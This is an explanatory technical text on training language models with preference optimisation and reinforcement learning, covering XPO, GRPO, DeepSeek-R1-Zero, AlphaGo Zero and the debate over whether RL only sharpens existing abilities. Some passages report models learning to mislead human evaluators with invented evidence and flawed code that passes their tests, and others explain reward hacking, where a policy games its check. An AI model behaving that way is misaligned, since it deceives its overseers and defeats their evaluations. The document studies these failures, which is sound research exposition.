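where y_ref runs over the responses the reference model wrote and w sets the strength of the added term. The term lowers the probability of familiar responses, and because probabilities must add up to one, other responses become more likely. The DPO loss resists this change wherever the labels show that the familiar responses are better.

The method uses optimism in the face of uncertainty, which means the learner acts as if untested options were as good as they could be given the evidence. The policy earns a high reward if this guess is right, and the judge's label corrects the guess if it is wrong.

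In the two-response example, the first pair probably contains the ordinary response twice, so the DPO loss can't distinguish the policies. The added term favours the policy that writes the good response, so training no longer depends on sampling that response by chance. In the next round, the judge compares the good response with the ordinary one and prefers the good one 62% of the time. In the four-response example, the term would likewise push the policy towards D whether D is worth 5 or 0, and the judge's comparisons would then determine which.

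The guarantee for XPO after T rounds is, up to logarithms in T,

shortfall ≤ constant × √(C_cov × log(number of possible policies) / T)

The term C_cov measures how well the best possible sampling distribution covers all the policies, rather than how well the reference model does. For two responses, sampling each half the time covers every policy with a constant of 2, whereas the reference model's coverage constant at β = 0.01 is about 268,000. The guarantee therefore doesn't require the reference model to write the good response at a reasonable rate.

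The theorem requires the Bradley–Terry model to hold and the set of policies to include the best one. If the policies have no useful structure, C_cov can be as large as the number of possible responses, which is enormous for long texts. The constant also grows as exp(2R), where R is the largest possible reward, so a maximum reward of 5 multiplies it by about 22,000. The theorem also assumes that training finds the exact minimum of the new loss, which Xie and colleagues expect to become harder as β falls.

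An earlier version of their paper includes an experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. A separate preference model acted as the judge over three rounds.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.1 | 9.4 | 73.5 |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 23.3 | 19.2 | 77.8 |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 27.3 | 24.9 | 72.9 |
| XPO, round 1 | 22.1 | 18.7 | 76.6 |
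| XPO, round 3 | 29.4 | 27.2 | 76.0 |
| Iterative DPO with best and worst of 8 responses | 31.7 | 23.1 | 78.6 |

XPO finished about two points ahead of ordinary iterative DPO on both chat benchmarks. But Xie and colleagues caution that another random seed can shift such win rates by 3 to 4 points, so the lead could be due to chance. The method in the last row explores more simply, by sampling eight responses and pairing the best with the worst. It did better than XPO on two of the three tests but needed four times as many responses. The benchmarks also don't measure whether XPO found responses that the starting model almost never wrote, which it was designed to do.

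### When the judge prefers the wrong response

Finding D helps only if the judge evaluates it correctly. Suppose D's true reward is 0, but the judge likes thoroughness without limit and prefers D to C 88% of the time. New comparisons then repeat the mistake in every round. After the four rounds of online DPO described above, the model would produce D 94% of the time and earn an average true reward of 0.19, the same result as over-optimising a fixed reward model.

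Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training for human approval can push a policy towards such errors. Some of their 7-billion-parameter models answered questions about long passages and argued for their answers, while others wrote programs. The researchers checked the results against hidden correct answers and test suites. They used PPO to train the models on automatic stand-ins for human approval. For the reading questions, these were reward models fitted to human judgments, either of similar answers or of general chat responses. For programming, the stand-in was whether a program passed the two simplest tests, since the human evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

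People then judged 250 outputs from each model without knowing which model had written them. They had three minutes for a reading question and ten for a program, and earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in human approval | Judgments that were wrong, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
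| Reading, general chat preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the share of correct outputs barely changed. Each reading question had only two possible answers, so evaluators who were wrong 58.5% of the time did worse than chance. The trained models had learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to write flawed programs that passed the evaluators' tests.

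These evaluators accepted more of the wrong outputs after training than before, so fresh judgments from them would have been a poor correction. The strict time limits probably made the problem worse, since the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens and the correct answers came from several people who had read without a time limit. No person gave labels during this training, so it is not a direct test of online human feedback.

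Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the problem with a probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal representations. The same method had almost perfectly detected flawed code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but it did no better than chance on the models trained for approval.

Automatic judges also miss some aspects of quality. In the 2025 experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues, responses to open-ended instructions grew longer during online training because the reward model gave longer responses higher scores. Training on chat prompts with this reward model alone also reduced accuracy on Math500, a set of mathematics problems, to 35.0%. When the researchers added mathematics problems with the automatic check to the same training run, accuracy instead rose above its starting level, to 57.3%. The AlpacaEval score, with GPT-4o as the judge,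 was 65.6%, slightly above the 62.8% from chat training alone. A second judge can therefore protect a quality that the first one misses, provided that someone knows which quality is at risk. Training on mathematics first and chat afterwards left Math500 accuracy at only 33.3%, so the order of training also mattered.

### Preferences that run in a circle

Even an attentive judge may have preferences that no reward can represent. Wang and colleagues point to experiments from 1969 in which people's choices were circular. The majority's preferences can also be circular when every labeller is consistent. If one labeller ranks three responses X, Y, Z, another ranks them Y, Z, X and a third ranks them Z, X, Y, then two out of three prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X.

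A less symmetrical circle shows how this affects training. Each entry below is how often the judge prefers the row's response to the column's.

| | Over X | Over Y | Over Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | 90% | 30% |
| Y | 10% | 50% | 60% |
| Z | 70% | 40% | 50% |

Each response loses to one of the others more often than not, so none is the best. If all pairs appear equally often, the Bradley–Terry model gives X the highest reward, because X wins 60% of its comparisons overall, compared with 55% for Z and 35% for Y. Maximising that reward means always writing X, even though the judge prefers Z to X 70% of the time.

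If X is preferred to Y, Z to X, and Y to Z, online training can move a policy from writing Y to writing X, then Z, and then Y again. Comparing each new policy only with the previous one would show three wins in a row, even though the last policy writes the same response as the first.

Wang and colleagues use a different goal, the von Neumann winner. It is a policy whose responses the judge prefers at least half the time against those of any other policy. Such a policy always exists if it may choose at random. To find it here, let x, y and z be the probabilities of writing X, Y and Z. They must make the policy win exactly half the time against each response:

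- against X: 0.5x + 0.1y + 0.7z = 0.5
- against Y: 0.9x + 0.5y + 0.4z = 0.5
- against Z: 0.3x + 0.6y + 0.5z = 0.5

Since the probabilities add up to one, the first equation reduces to z = 2y and the second to z = 4x, so the policy writes X one seventh of the time, Y two sevenths and Z four sevenths. Another policy that mixes the three responses also wins 50% of the time against it, because its win rate is an average of their 50% rates. X has the highest Bradley–Terry reward, but this policy writes it least often.

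One way to find such a policy is to train two copies against each other. Both respond to the same prompt, and the copy whose response the judge prefers receives a reward of 1 while the other receives 0. Wang and colleagues prove that this works when preferences depend only on the final outcome and each copy uses an algorithm whose average reward approaches that of the best fixed policy in hindsight, even as its opponent changes. Researchers call the search for such a policy in language models Nash learning from human feedback, after the Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

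When a single reward explains the preferences, as in the four-response example, the von Neumann winner always writes the best response. Even when preferences among the responses in the data form a circle, a response outside the data may still be better. If the judge preferred a fourth response to each of X, Y and Z 60% of the time, the von Neumann winner would always write that response.

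## Maximising a checkable score: how an answer nobody supplied is found

An automatic check can replace the judge in online training. It scores each response separately, so training needs no preference labels, and it can score a response that nobody has demonstrated or compared. If the check gives D a high score, training starts to make D common once the policy writes it by chance.

### One update of GRPO

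*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO as a cheaper alternative to PPO. PPO compares each response's reward with a predicted reward, which usually comes from a second model about as large as the policy. GRPO uses the average score of a group of responses to the same prompt instead. One update has five steps:

1. The current policy writes a group of responses to a prompt.
2. The check scores each response, typically 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
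3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean score from each score.
4. It divides each result by the standard deviation of the group's scores. The outcome is the response's advantage.
5. It adjusts the policy to make responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Larger advantages have larger effects.

Suppose that only D passes the check and that the group has 16 responses, as it did for R1-Zero. If D appears once, the mean is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is about 0.242. D's advantage is 0.9375/0.242, or about 3.9, and every other response's is −0.0625/0.242, or about −0.26. In general, if k of G responses pass,

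advantage of a pass = √((G − k)/k)

advantage of a fail = −√(k/(G − k))

A rare success therefore gets a strong push, while a success shared by half the group has an advantage of only 1.

GRPO's update uses only the prompt, the policy's own responses and their scores. It compares the responses by score, so nobody has to judge pairs or write D beforehand. Other parts of training can still use human examples. In *DeepSeekMath*, the starting model had already been through SFT, and the scores came from a learned reward model. GRPO raised the starting model's accuracy on the MATH benchmark from 46.8% to 51.7%.

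In the version described in *DeepSeek-R1*, an update gains nothing from raising a response's probability above 1 + ε times its previous value. With ε at 0.2, one success would justify raising D's probability from 0.1% to only 0.12%. For the first reinforcement learning stage of R1, the model that followed R1-Zero, DeepSeek set ε to 10, which would allow D's probability to reach 1.1%. The chance of D appearing in the next group would then be 16% instead of 1.9%. *DeepSeek-R1* warns that a high limit can make training unstable.

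The difficulty is finding D, and the KL penalty hardly matters here. At the strength used in *DeepSeekMath*, β = 0.04, a reward of 1 multiplies D's weight by exp(25), or about 70 billion, so the best policy with this penalty writes D almost every time.

### When every response fails

A group of 16 contains D only 1.6% of the time, so on average D first appears in about the 63rd group. In groups without D, every score is 0, so the mean and standard deviation are also 0. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a small constant that keeps division by the standard deviation stable. Every advantage is then 0, and the policy learns nothing from the check.

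Larger groups are somewhat more likely to contain D. Lambert notes that GRPO often uses many samples per prompt because the advantage depends entirely on how a response compares with the rest of its group. With 64 samples, the number used in *DeepSeekMath*, a group would contain D 6.2% of the time. But the solution to a hard problem can be far rarer than one in a thousand.

Problems that are too easy also provide no signal, because every response passes. If each response passes with probability p, a group contains both passes and fails with probability

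1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

For a group of 16, this is 1.6% at p = 0.001, 56% at p = 0.05, nearly 100% at p = 0.5 and 15% at p = 0.99.

A graded score can provide a training signal before D appears. Suppose the check returns the true reward, and a group contains A eight times, B five times and C three times. The mean reward is 1.69, and the advantages are about −0.90 for A, 0.41 for B and 1.71 for C. Training therefore favours C, even though no response in the group would have passed the stricter check.

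Whether this leads to D depends on how the policy generalises. If thoroughness and clarity determine the policy's probabilities, moving towards C can also make D more likely. When such a policy matches the best policy at β = 1, it writes D 1.9% of the time, and more than a quarter of groups contain D. If the policy instead has a separate entry for each response, moving towards C doesn't make D more likely, and the policy may converge on C before D ever appears.

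Graded scores are easiest to define when a task has parts. For example, a program can earn credit for each test it passes. *DeepSeekMath* also describes scoring each step of a mathematical solution, but those scores come from another model, which can make mistakes.

### What the developers still supply

Developers supply the starting model, the problems and the check for this kind of reinforcement learning, though it is sometimes described as learning unaided. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero's starting model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, including a lot of mathematics and code. According to the paper, this training let the model generate plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. Some web pages in the training data also contained answers written by OpenAI's models. R1-Zero skipped supervised fine-tuning, but its pretraining text probably included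 many examples of reasoning.

Training also gets information from the problems. DeepSeek's mathematics set had 26,000 questions with reference answers, and left out proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. Somebody already knew each final answer, so training only had to find a way to reach it. A test suite requires less prior knowledge, because a program that nobody has written before can pass it. But somebody still has to decide what the program should do and how to test it.

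The paper concludes that the key to better reasoning is hard questions, a reliable way to check answers and enough computation, rather than large-scale human annotation. This describes the process more precisely than "unaided" does, because people still specify what counts as success, though they don't demonstrate how to achieve it.

### Getting the first success

A curriculum starts with easier problems and moves to harder ones as the policy improves. It requires problems of varying difficulty that a check can score, but no demonstrations. This is simple when a program generates the problems. For example, the model might have to sort three words at first and ten later. This works only if skill on the easier problems transfers to the harder ones.

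Developers can also give the policy part of a solution. Suppose a problem takes three steps, and the policy gets each one right 10% of the time. It solves the whole problem once in 1,000 attempts, like D. If the prompt includes the first two steps, the policy succeeds 10% of the time, and 81% of groups of 16 attempts contain a success. Once training has raised its accuracy on the last step to 90%, the prompt can include only the first step, and the policy succeeds about 9% of the time. Raising its accuracy on the second step to 90% in the same way lets it solve the whole problem about 8% of the time. This method directly reintroduces demonstrations, because somebody or something has to write the correct steps.

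A hint, such as the name of a useful method or a solution to a similar problem, reveals less. In *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) added two worked examples to half of the prompts at the start of training, then gradually reduced that share to zero. They tested this on Q, a specialised programming language that rarely appears in public code. Programs earned partial credit for each test they passed and a bonus for passing all five.

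| Training | Valid Q code | Tests passed | Programs passing every test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| None, with worked examples in the prompt | 4.3% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| GRPO | 89.1% | 27.3% | 5.0% |
| GRPO with worked examples early in training | 80.9% | 43.0% | 26.3% |

Ordinary GRPO mostly taught the model to write valid code, even with partial credit. The worked examples made complete solutions about five times as common, even though the final model saw none when tested. They barely helped the untrained model, so the benefit came from combining them with reinforcement learning.

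This method brings back demonstrations, but the examples solved other problems and the model received rewards only for its own responses, so it still had to find each solution itself. On five puzzle tasks, GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, wrote the reasoning in the examples. Combined with GRPO, the method improved the results of two small models on every task. With another algorithm, it made one of those models worse on two tasks, and accuracy on matrix manipulation fell from 8.7% to 1.7%.

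Another remedy uses guidance from an earlier training run. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained a model with reinforcement learning, then started again from the same base model. During the first 60 steps of the second run, the earlier model influenced one of every 16 responses. In those responses, whenever the new policy chose a token to which the earlier model gave a much lower probability, the earlier model supplied a replacement. Training used such a response only if its answer was correct.

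The method requires no human demonstrations, but the earlier model's choices act as partial ones. The paper reports faster learning and better results on mathematics. The method works only if the first run learned something useful, so it can't help with a response that neither model ever writes.

An exploration bonus rewards the policy for trying unfamiliar responses, whether or not they pass the check. Xie and colleagues added a term to online DPO for this purpose, which lowers the probability of familiar responses. Bonuses need no demonstrations, but they don't show which unfamiliar responses are promising. For long texts, nearly all unfamiliar responses are useless, so a bonus helps most when there are few possible responses or the policy already favours sensible ones.

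### AlphaGo Zero

Board games avoid much of this difficulty. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned Go by playing against itself, starting with random moves and using no human games. Its neural network gave each possible move a probability and estimated the chance of winning from the current position.

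Before each move, AlphaGo Zero searched ahead 1,600 times. At each point in the search, it followed the move with the highest value of

average value found so far + bonus

The bonus was proportional to the network's probability for the move and shrank each time the search tried that move. The search therefore tried neglected moves while still returning to promising ones. Random noise added to the probabilities gave every move a chance of being tried.

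The search usually found stronger moves than the network would have chosen alone. Training then adjusted the network to make those moves more probable and to predict the winner more accurately, which made the next searches stronger. Like GRPO, this method replaces demonstrations with a score, which here is a win or a loss.

Self-play also avoids the problem of a missing learning signal. Every game has a winner and a loser, so even random play shows which moves led to better results. The opponent improves at the same rate as the player, so the games automatically get harder as the player gets better. A language model has no such guarantee of a signal on a hard mathematics problem, because all of its attempts can fail.

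Silver and colleagues trained a network identical to the self-taught program's to predict the moves of human experts. This network was stronger at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught program beat it within 24 hours. After 72 hours, the self-taught program won 100 games to 0 against AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. It came to prefer previously unknown corner sequences.

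The comparison shows that learning from wins can produce much stronger play than imitation, but not that starting from human games does lasting harm. The closest evidence of such harm comes from AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning algorithm but began by imitating human games. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat it 89 games to 11. But AlphaGo Master also used features designed by people, so the human games may not explain the difference.

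Much of AlphaGo Zero's strength came from searching during play. Its rating was 5,185 with search and 3,055 when it played the network's most probable move without searching. These results don't show that it found the best available moves, because a rating measures strength only relative to other players.

Go is unusually well suited to this approach. The developers gave the program the rules, so it could simulate any sequence of moves and score the result perfectly. The score also measures exactly what the program is supposed to do, which is to win the game.

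### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

R1-Zero is a language model trained using the same idea, with GRPO instead of tree search. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, each of its 10,400 training steps used 16 responses to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million responses. The prompt required the model to reason before answering but didn't specify how.

During training, the model's average accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%. Both results are well above the average human competitor's score. The model's responses also grew much longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried alternative approaches, although post-training included no demonstrations of how to do so.

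R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. The model was also weak at writing and open-ended questions, which its reward didn't cover. To fix these problems, DeepSeek collected correct, readable responses from R1-Zero, had people rewrite some in a more natural style, and used a language model to rewrite more. SFT on thousands of the resulting examples was the first step towards R1. The table compares R1-Zero with the model after this step and with the final R1.

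| Benchmark | R1-Zero | After SFT on rewritten responses | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 79.8 |
| Chinese mathematics olympiad (CNMO) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 78.8 |
| Advanced science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 71.5 |
| Following exact instructions (IFEval) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 83.3 |
| Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 87.6 |

The demonstrations greatly improved instruction following and conversation but made reasoning worse, which the paper attributes to the small number of examples. Later stages added more demonstrations, more reinforcement learning and learned reward models for general tasks. The final R1 still scored below R1-Zero in science and on the Chinese olympiad.

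The paper argues that human solutions can limit a model because they often leave out the steps where people check and revise their work. The table is consistent with this argument but doesn't prove it, since the versions differ in several ways. The rewritten examples also began as R1-Zero's own responses, so reinforcement learning had found the solutions later used as demonstrations.

R1-Zero's gains show that rewarding answers that pass a check can make correct solutions much more common, even without worked solutions to copy. They don't show whether the starting model could already have solved the same problems given enough attempts. Researchers study that question with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled responses is correct.

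### Whether the highest-scoring answer is the best

A pass-or-fail check treats all passing responses as equally good. Suppose a fifth response, E, passes the check but has a true reward of 0. If the reference model writes E 0.2% of the time and D 0.1% of the time, the KL-penalised objective keeps E twice as likely as D, because both get the same reward from the check. When β is low, the best policy passes the check almost every time but writes E two thirds of the time. Its average true reward is about 1.67, slightly below the reference model's 1.70.

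Smaller differences between what the score rewards and what people prefer are common. A correct answer with a clear explanation earns the same reward as one with an unreadable explanation. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that when DeepSeek later added a reward for keeping to one language, performance fell slightly but the responses became easier to read. So the response most likely to pass was not always the one people preferred.

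A correct final answer also doesn't show that the reasoning led to it. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 40 tasks and tested its reasoning. First, they cut the reasoning short at different points and measured how much the probability of the final answer changed. If it barely changed, the answer was effectively fixed before the reasoning began. Second, they had another model work out the answer from the reasoning, with and without the question. If the two results differed, the reasoning was incomplete or unclear on its own.

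Training generally improved accuracy, but the first measure fell on 19 tasks and the second on 17. Both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On tasks where both measures ended low, training the model to answer without reasoning worked about as well. Adding the two measures to the reward improved the reasoning without reducing accuracy, so the original check had just not rewarded better reasoning.

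A check can also reward lucky guesses. DeepSeek's training problems for R1 included 22,000 multiple-choice questions with four to eight options. With four options, a random guess is correct 25% of the time, and 99% of groups of 16 random guesses contain at least one correct answer. GRPO then makes the whole correct response more likely, including any reasoning that had nothing to do with the answer.

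Responses that pass the check without doing the task are a more serious problem. This reward hacking can happen whenever the check covers only some of what people want. A program may handle the tested cases and fail on others, or an agent may find a way to influence the check's result instead of doing the work. GRPO rewards such a response exactly as it would a real solution. If gaming the check is easier than solving the problem, the policy is likely to find that first, and a better search makes this more likely.

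Better checks can close some of these gaps. *DeepSeek-R1* describes how the developers prepared programming data by generating candidate tests with a language model, removing those that correct programs failed, then keeping those that exposed flaws in incorrect programs. This filtering makes it harder for a faulty program to pass, but it requires existing solutions, so the check can depend on demonstrations even when the policy never sees them. The resulting tests also can't check a requirement that nobody thought to include.

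## Whether reinforcement learning exceeds what its starting model could already produce

Reinforcement learning could have produced R1-Zero's large gains in mathematics in two ways. It may have taught the model to solve problems it could not solve before. Or the model may already have written correct solutions once in every few hundred attempts, and training may have made them common. Researchers call the second explanation sharpening.

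The two explanations imply different limits. In the four-response example, the starting model writes D once in 1,000 attempts, so sharpening is enough to make D the usual response. But if reinforcement learning only sharpens, it can't reach a response that the starting model would write once in a trillion attempts, however good that response is.

### Measuring what a model can solve in k attempts

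Most of the evidence uses pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. If each response is correct with probability p and the samples are independent, then for one problem

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If only D counts as correct, pass@1,000 is 63%. A batch of 1,000 attempts contains one D on average, but some batches contain two or three, and 37% contain none. Reaching 95% takes about 3,000 attempts.

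Nobody knows p for a real problem. Researchers therefore sample n responses, count the c correct ones and calculate

estimate of pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses out of n. The fraction is the share of possible batches that contain only wrong responses. With ten responses, two of them correct, there are 252 possible batches of five. Of these, 56 contain no correct response, so the estimate of pass@5 is 77.8%. The estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average, because every batch is a fair sample of five attempts. Putting the observed success rate of 20% into the first formula gives 67.2%, and that shortcut is too low on average.

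When k equals n, the estimate for a problem is 1 if any sample was correct and 0 otherwise. The pass@k curve at that point can therefore depend on a single response per problem.

A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems, and training can raise it for small k while lowering it for large k. Suppose a benchmark has two problems:

| | Success rate on problem 1 | Success rate on problem 2 | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
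|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is far better with one attempt, but the starting model overtakes it at 18 attempts.

### The case for sharpening

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this crossing in real models. For mathematics, they mainly compared four base models (Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B) with versions trained with GRPO to give correct answers. They sampled 128 or 1,024 responses per problem, depending on the benchmark. They also tested models for programming and for mathematics problems with pictures.

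The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the 32B starting model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

The team also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves and tested it at several stages.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
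|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Pass@1 on the training problems more than quadrupled, while pass@256 fell slightly. The paper's claim that starting models consistently score higher at large k is a little too strong. On MATH500, the model after 150 steps scored higher than its starting model, and so did versions trained with five other algorithms, but the leads were at most 1.2 points.

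Of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, the 7B starting model solved 23 at least once and the trained model solved 19, all of them among the 23. The starting model also assigned high probability to the trained model's responses, which suggests that it could have written them. But this result comes from only two problems, with 16 responses to each.

Training reduces the variety of a model's responses, which could explain why the trained model solves fewer problems than the starting model when both get many attempts. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its responses were as random as the starting model's. The trained model then did slightly better, but the starting model still solved more problems with many attempts.

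They attribute the limit to pretraining. A language model needs pretraining to find sensible responses at all, whereas AlphaGo Zero could start with random moves. But responses very different from what the pretrained model usually writes are mostly nonsense and fail the check, so training keeps favoring what it already writes. In the same study, SFT on responses from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, raised the curve at every k. Those responses contained solutions that were missing from the student's own samples.

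### Objections to the comparison

When k is large, a model can solve problems by lucky guessing. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a 64% chance of finding the right one within 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems each model had solved. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the starting model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On the AIME, after they removed problems that were easy to guess, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. These samples are small, but the curves also crossed in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass a whole test suite, so luck doesn't explain the result.

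The training runs were also short. The 450 steps in the table used about 460,000 responses, compared with 5.3 million for R1-Zero. Liu, Diao and colleagues argue in *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged reinforcement learning does expand what a model can solve. Cai, Fang and colleagues cite that work in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) as evidence that longer training can succeed if developers control it carefully. That control must matter, because pass@256 in the table kept falling as training went on. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much larger runs would overtake the starting model.

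Another objection concerns the choice of benchmarks. In a blog post accompanying their work on combining skills, Yuan and colleagues argue that the sharpening result holds only on tasks where the starting model already has a decent pass@k. On MATH500, for example, the starting model solves 96.2% of the problems in 256 attempts, so fewer than 4% are left for training to make solvable.

A solution that appears once in 1,000 attempts helps only someone who can check all 1,000. Yue and colleagues point out that with an astronomically large k, even random tokens would eventually form a correct solution, so "what the model could already produce" has no meaning without a limit on attempts. Making D common usually counts as a new ability if the limit is 100 attempts, but it counts as sharpening if the limit is 10,000.

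### Problems gained and problems lost

Later measurements of pass@k at large k are mixed. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), reinforcement learning raised the pass@1 of Qwen3-14B by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026) followed OLMo-2-1B through 13 stages of training on GSM8K. Pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%.

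Bangera and Gupta nevertheless interpret their result as sharpening, because the model already solved nearly everything in 256 attempts. The small rise in pass@256 is evidence against sharpening by the criterion of Yue and colleagues. Bangera and Gupta's better evidence comes from probes that detect reasoning mistakes. The probes worked about equally well at every stage, so training doesn't seem to have given the model a clearer representation of mistakes.

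The average can change little even when there are larger changes in both directions. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports that after GRPO, a model no longer solved 6.3% of the problems its starting model could solve, but newly solved 5.4%. Some of these changes must be due to chance. If two identical models each solve a problem once in 250 attempts on average, there is a 23% chance that the first fails in all 256 attempts while the second succeeds at least once. The figures are weak evidence of either learning or forgetting unless one is clearly larger than the other.

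*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) could explain why the results conflict. It finds that a model's internal representations hardly change during reinforcement learning, so the model mostly improves on problems that its existing features already suit. Training on hard problems can help it solve problems it couldn't solve before, but it also forgets easier ones. In heavily trained subjects the forgetting cancels the gains, but in other subjects the model forgets less and pass@k can rise.

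### How better steps produce new solutions

A model can go from rarely solving a problem to usually solving it without learning any new steps. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, each of which the model gets right half the time. If the steps succeed independently, the whole solution succeeds with probability 0.5^10, or about 0.1%, the same as D. Raising the success rate of each step to 80% gives 11%, and raising it to 95% gives 60%.

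If a model has a 50% chance of getting each step right, at least one of 1,024 attempts at a ten-step problem would succeed about 63% of the time, even before training. With 20 steps, the chance per attempt is about one in a million, and 1,024 attempts would produce a success only 0.1% of the time. If training raises the model's accuracy to 95% per step, it solves the 20-step problem 36% of the time. Training can't start with the 20-step problem, because nearly every group of attempts would fail and GRPO would have no signal. But it can improve the steps on shorter problems, where successes are common.

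In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on four artificial systems of algebra, including one based on the moves of a Rubik's cube and one on a simplified cipher machine. They used GRPO to train Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on 12,800 problems with a single operation each, then tested them on 800 problems that chained two to five operations.

Of the chains that a starting model had failed in all 128 attempts, 22.6% became solvable after training, which the team defined as a success rate of at least 12.5%. The average success rate on these newly solvable chains rose from zero to about 60%. Multiplying a model's success rates on the separate steps also predicted its success on whole chains well in most cases, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

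The team describes this as a new capability, but that label depends on stopping at 128 attempts. Zero successes in 128 attempts are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. In the paper's illustration, a model performs each of five steps correctly 30% of the time, so it completes all five 0.24% of the time. With the 1,024 attempts that Yue and colleagues sometimes used, that model would have about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. The two groups could therefore study the same model and disagree only about whether to call its improvement a new capability.

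In the same experiment, Llama and Gemma also got worse at some single operations they had already mastered, while Qwen mostly kept them. Wang and colleagues explain that GRPO maximises the average reward, so it can trade losses on some problems for gains on others. They give the same explanation for Yue and colleagues' crossing curves, as in the two-problem example.

### Whether models learn to combine skills

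Multiplying step probabilities assumes that the model will attempt the steps in sequence, which may itself be a skill. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, studied this skill with artificial functions that transform a string of letters. A model first learned individual functions from examples. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for predicting the result of applying one function to the output of another.

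After reinforcement learning, the model could handle pairs of functions it had never seen together, as well as chains of more than two functions, which were absent from its training. The ability also carried over to a different task if the model already knew that task's basic skills. Training on the same data by next-token prediction, as in SFT, had none of these effects. The functions were artificial, so the starting model is unlikely to have memorised the combinations during pretraining.

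In the blog post, reinforcement learning on single functions made the model better at those functions but didn't teach it to combine them. To learn that, it had to practise at least simple combinations. This appears to conflict with the results of Wang and colleagues, whose models trained only on single operations and then solved chains. The results may differ because Wang's models already knew how to work through a written expression one operation at a time, and needed only to make fewer mistakes.

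Other experiments support the idea that the model must already combine skills at least occasionally for reinforcement learning to help. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning on chains of three to five algebra problems helped substantially if earlier SFT had included chains of two, but brought no improvement otherwise, even though the model could do each part. *Select and Improve* describes this result as in tension with that of Yuan and colleagues, who found that knowing the parts was enough for reinforcement learning to help.

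*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) gives the clearest numbers for such a starting point. The task was again to apply a chain of string functions, this time four.

| Functions used | Reinforcement learning alone | After supervised training on combinations | After further reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 21 | under 3% | about 40% | about 50% |
| 11 that keep the string's length | under 3% | about 48% | about 61% |

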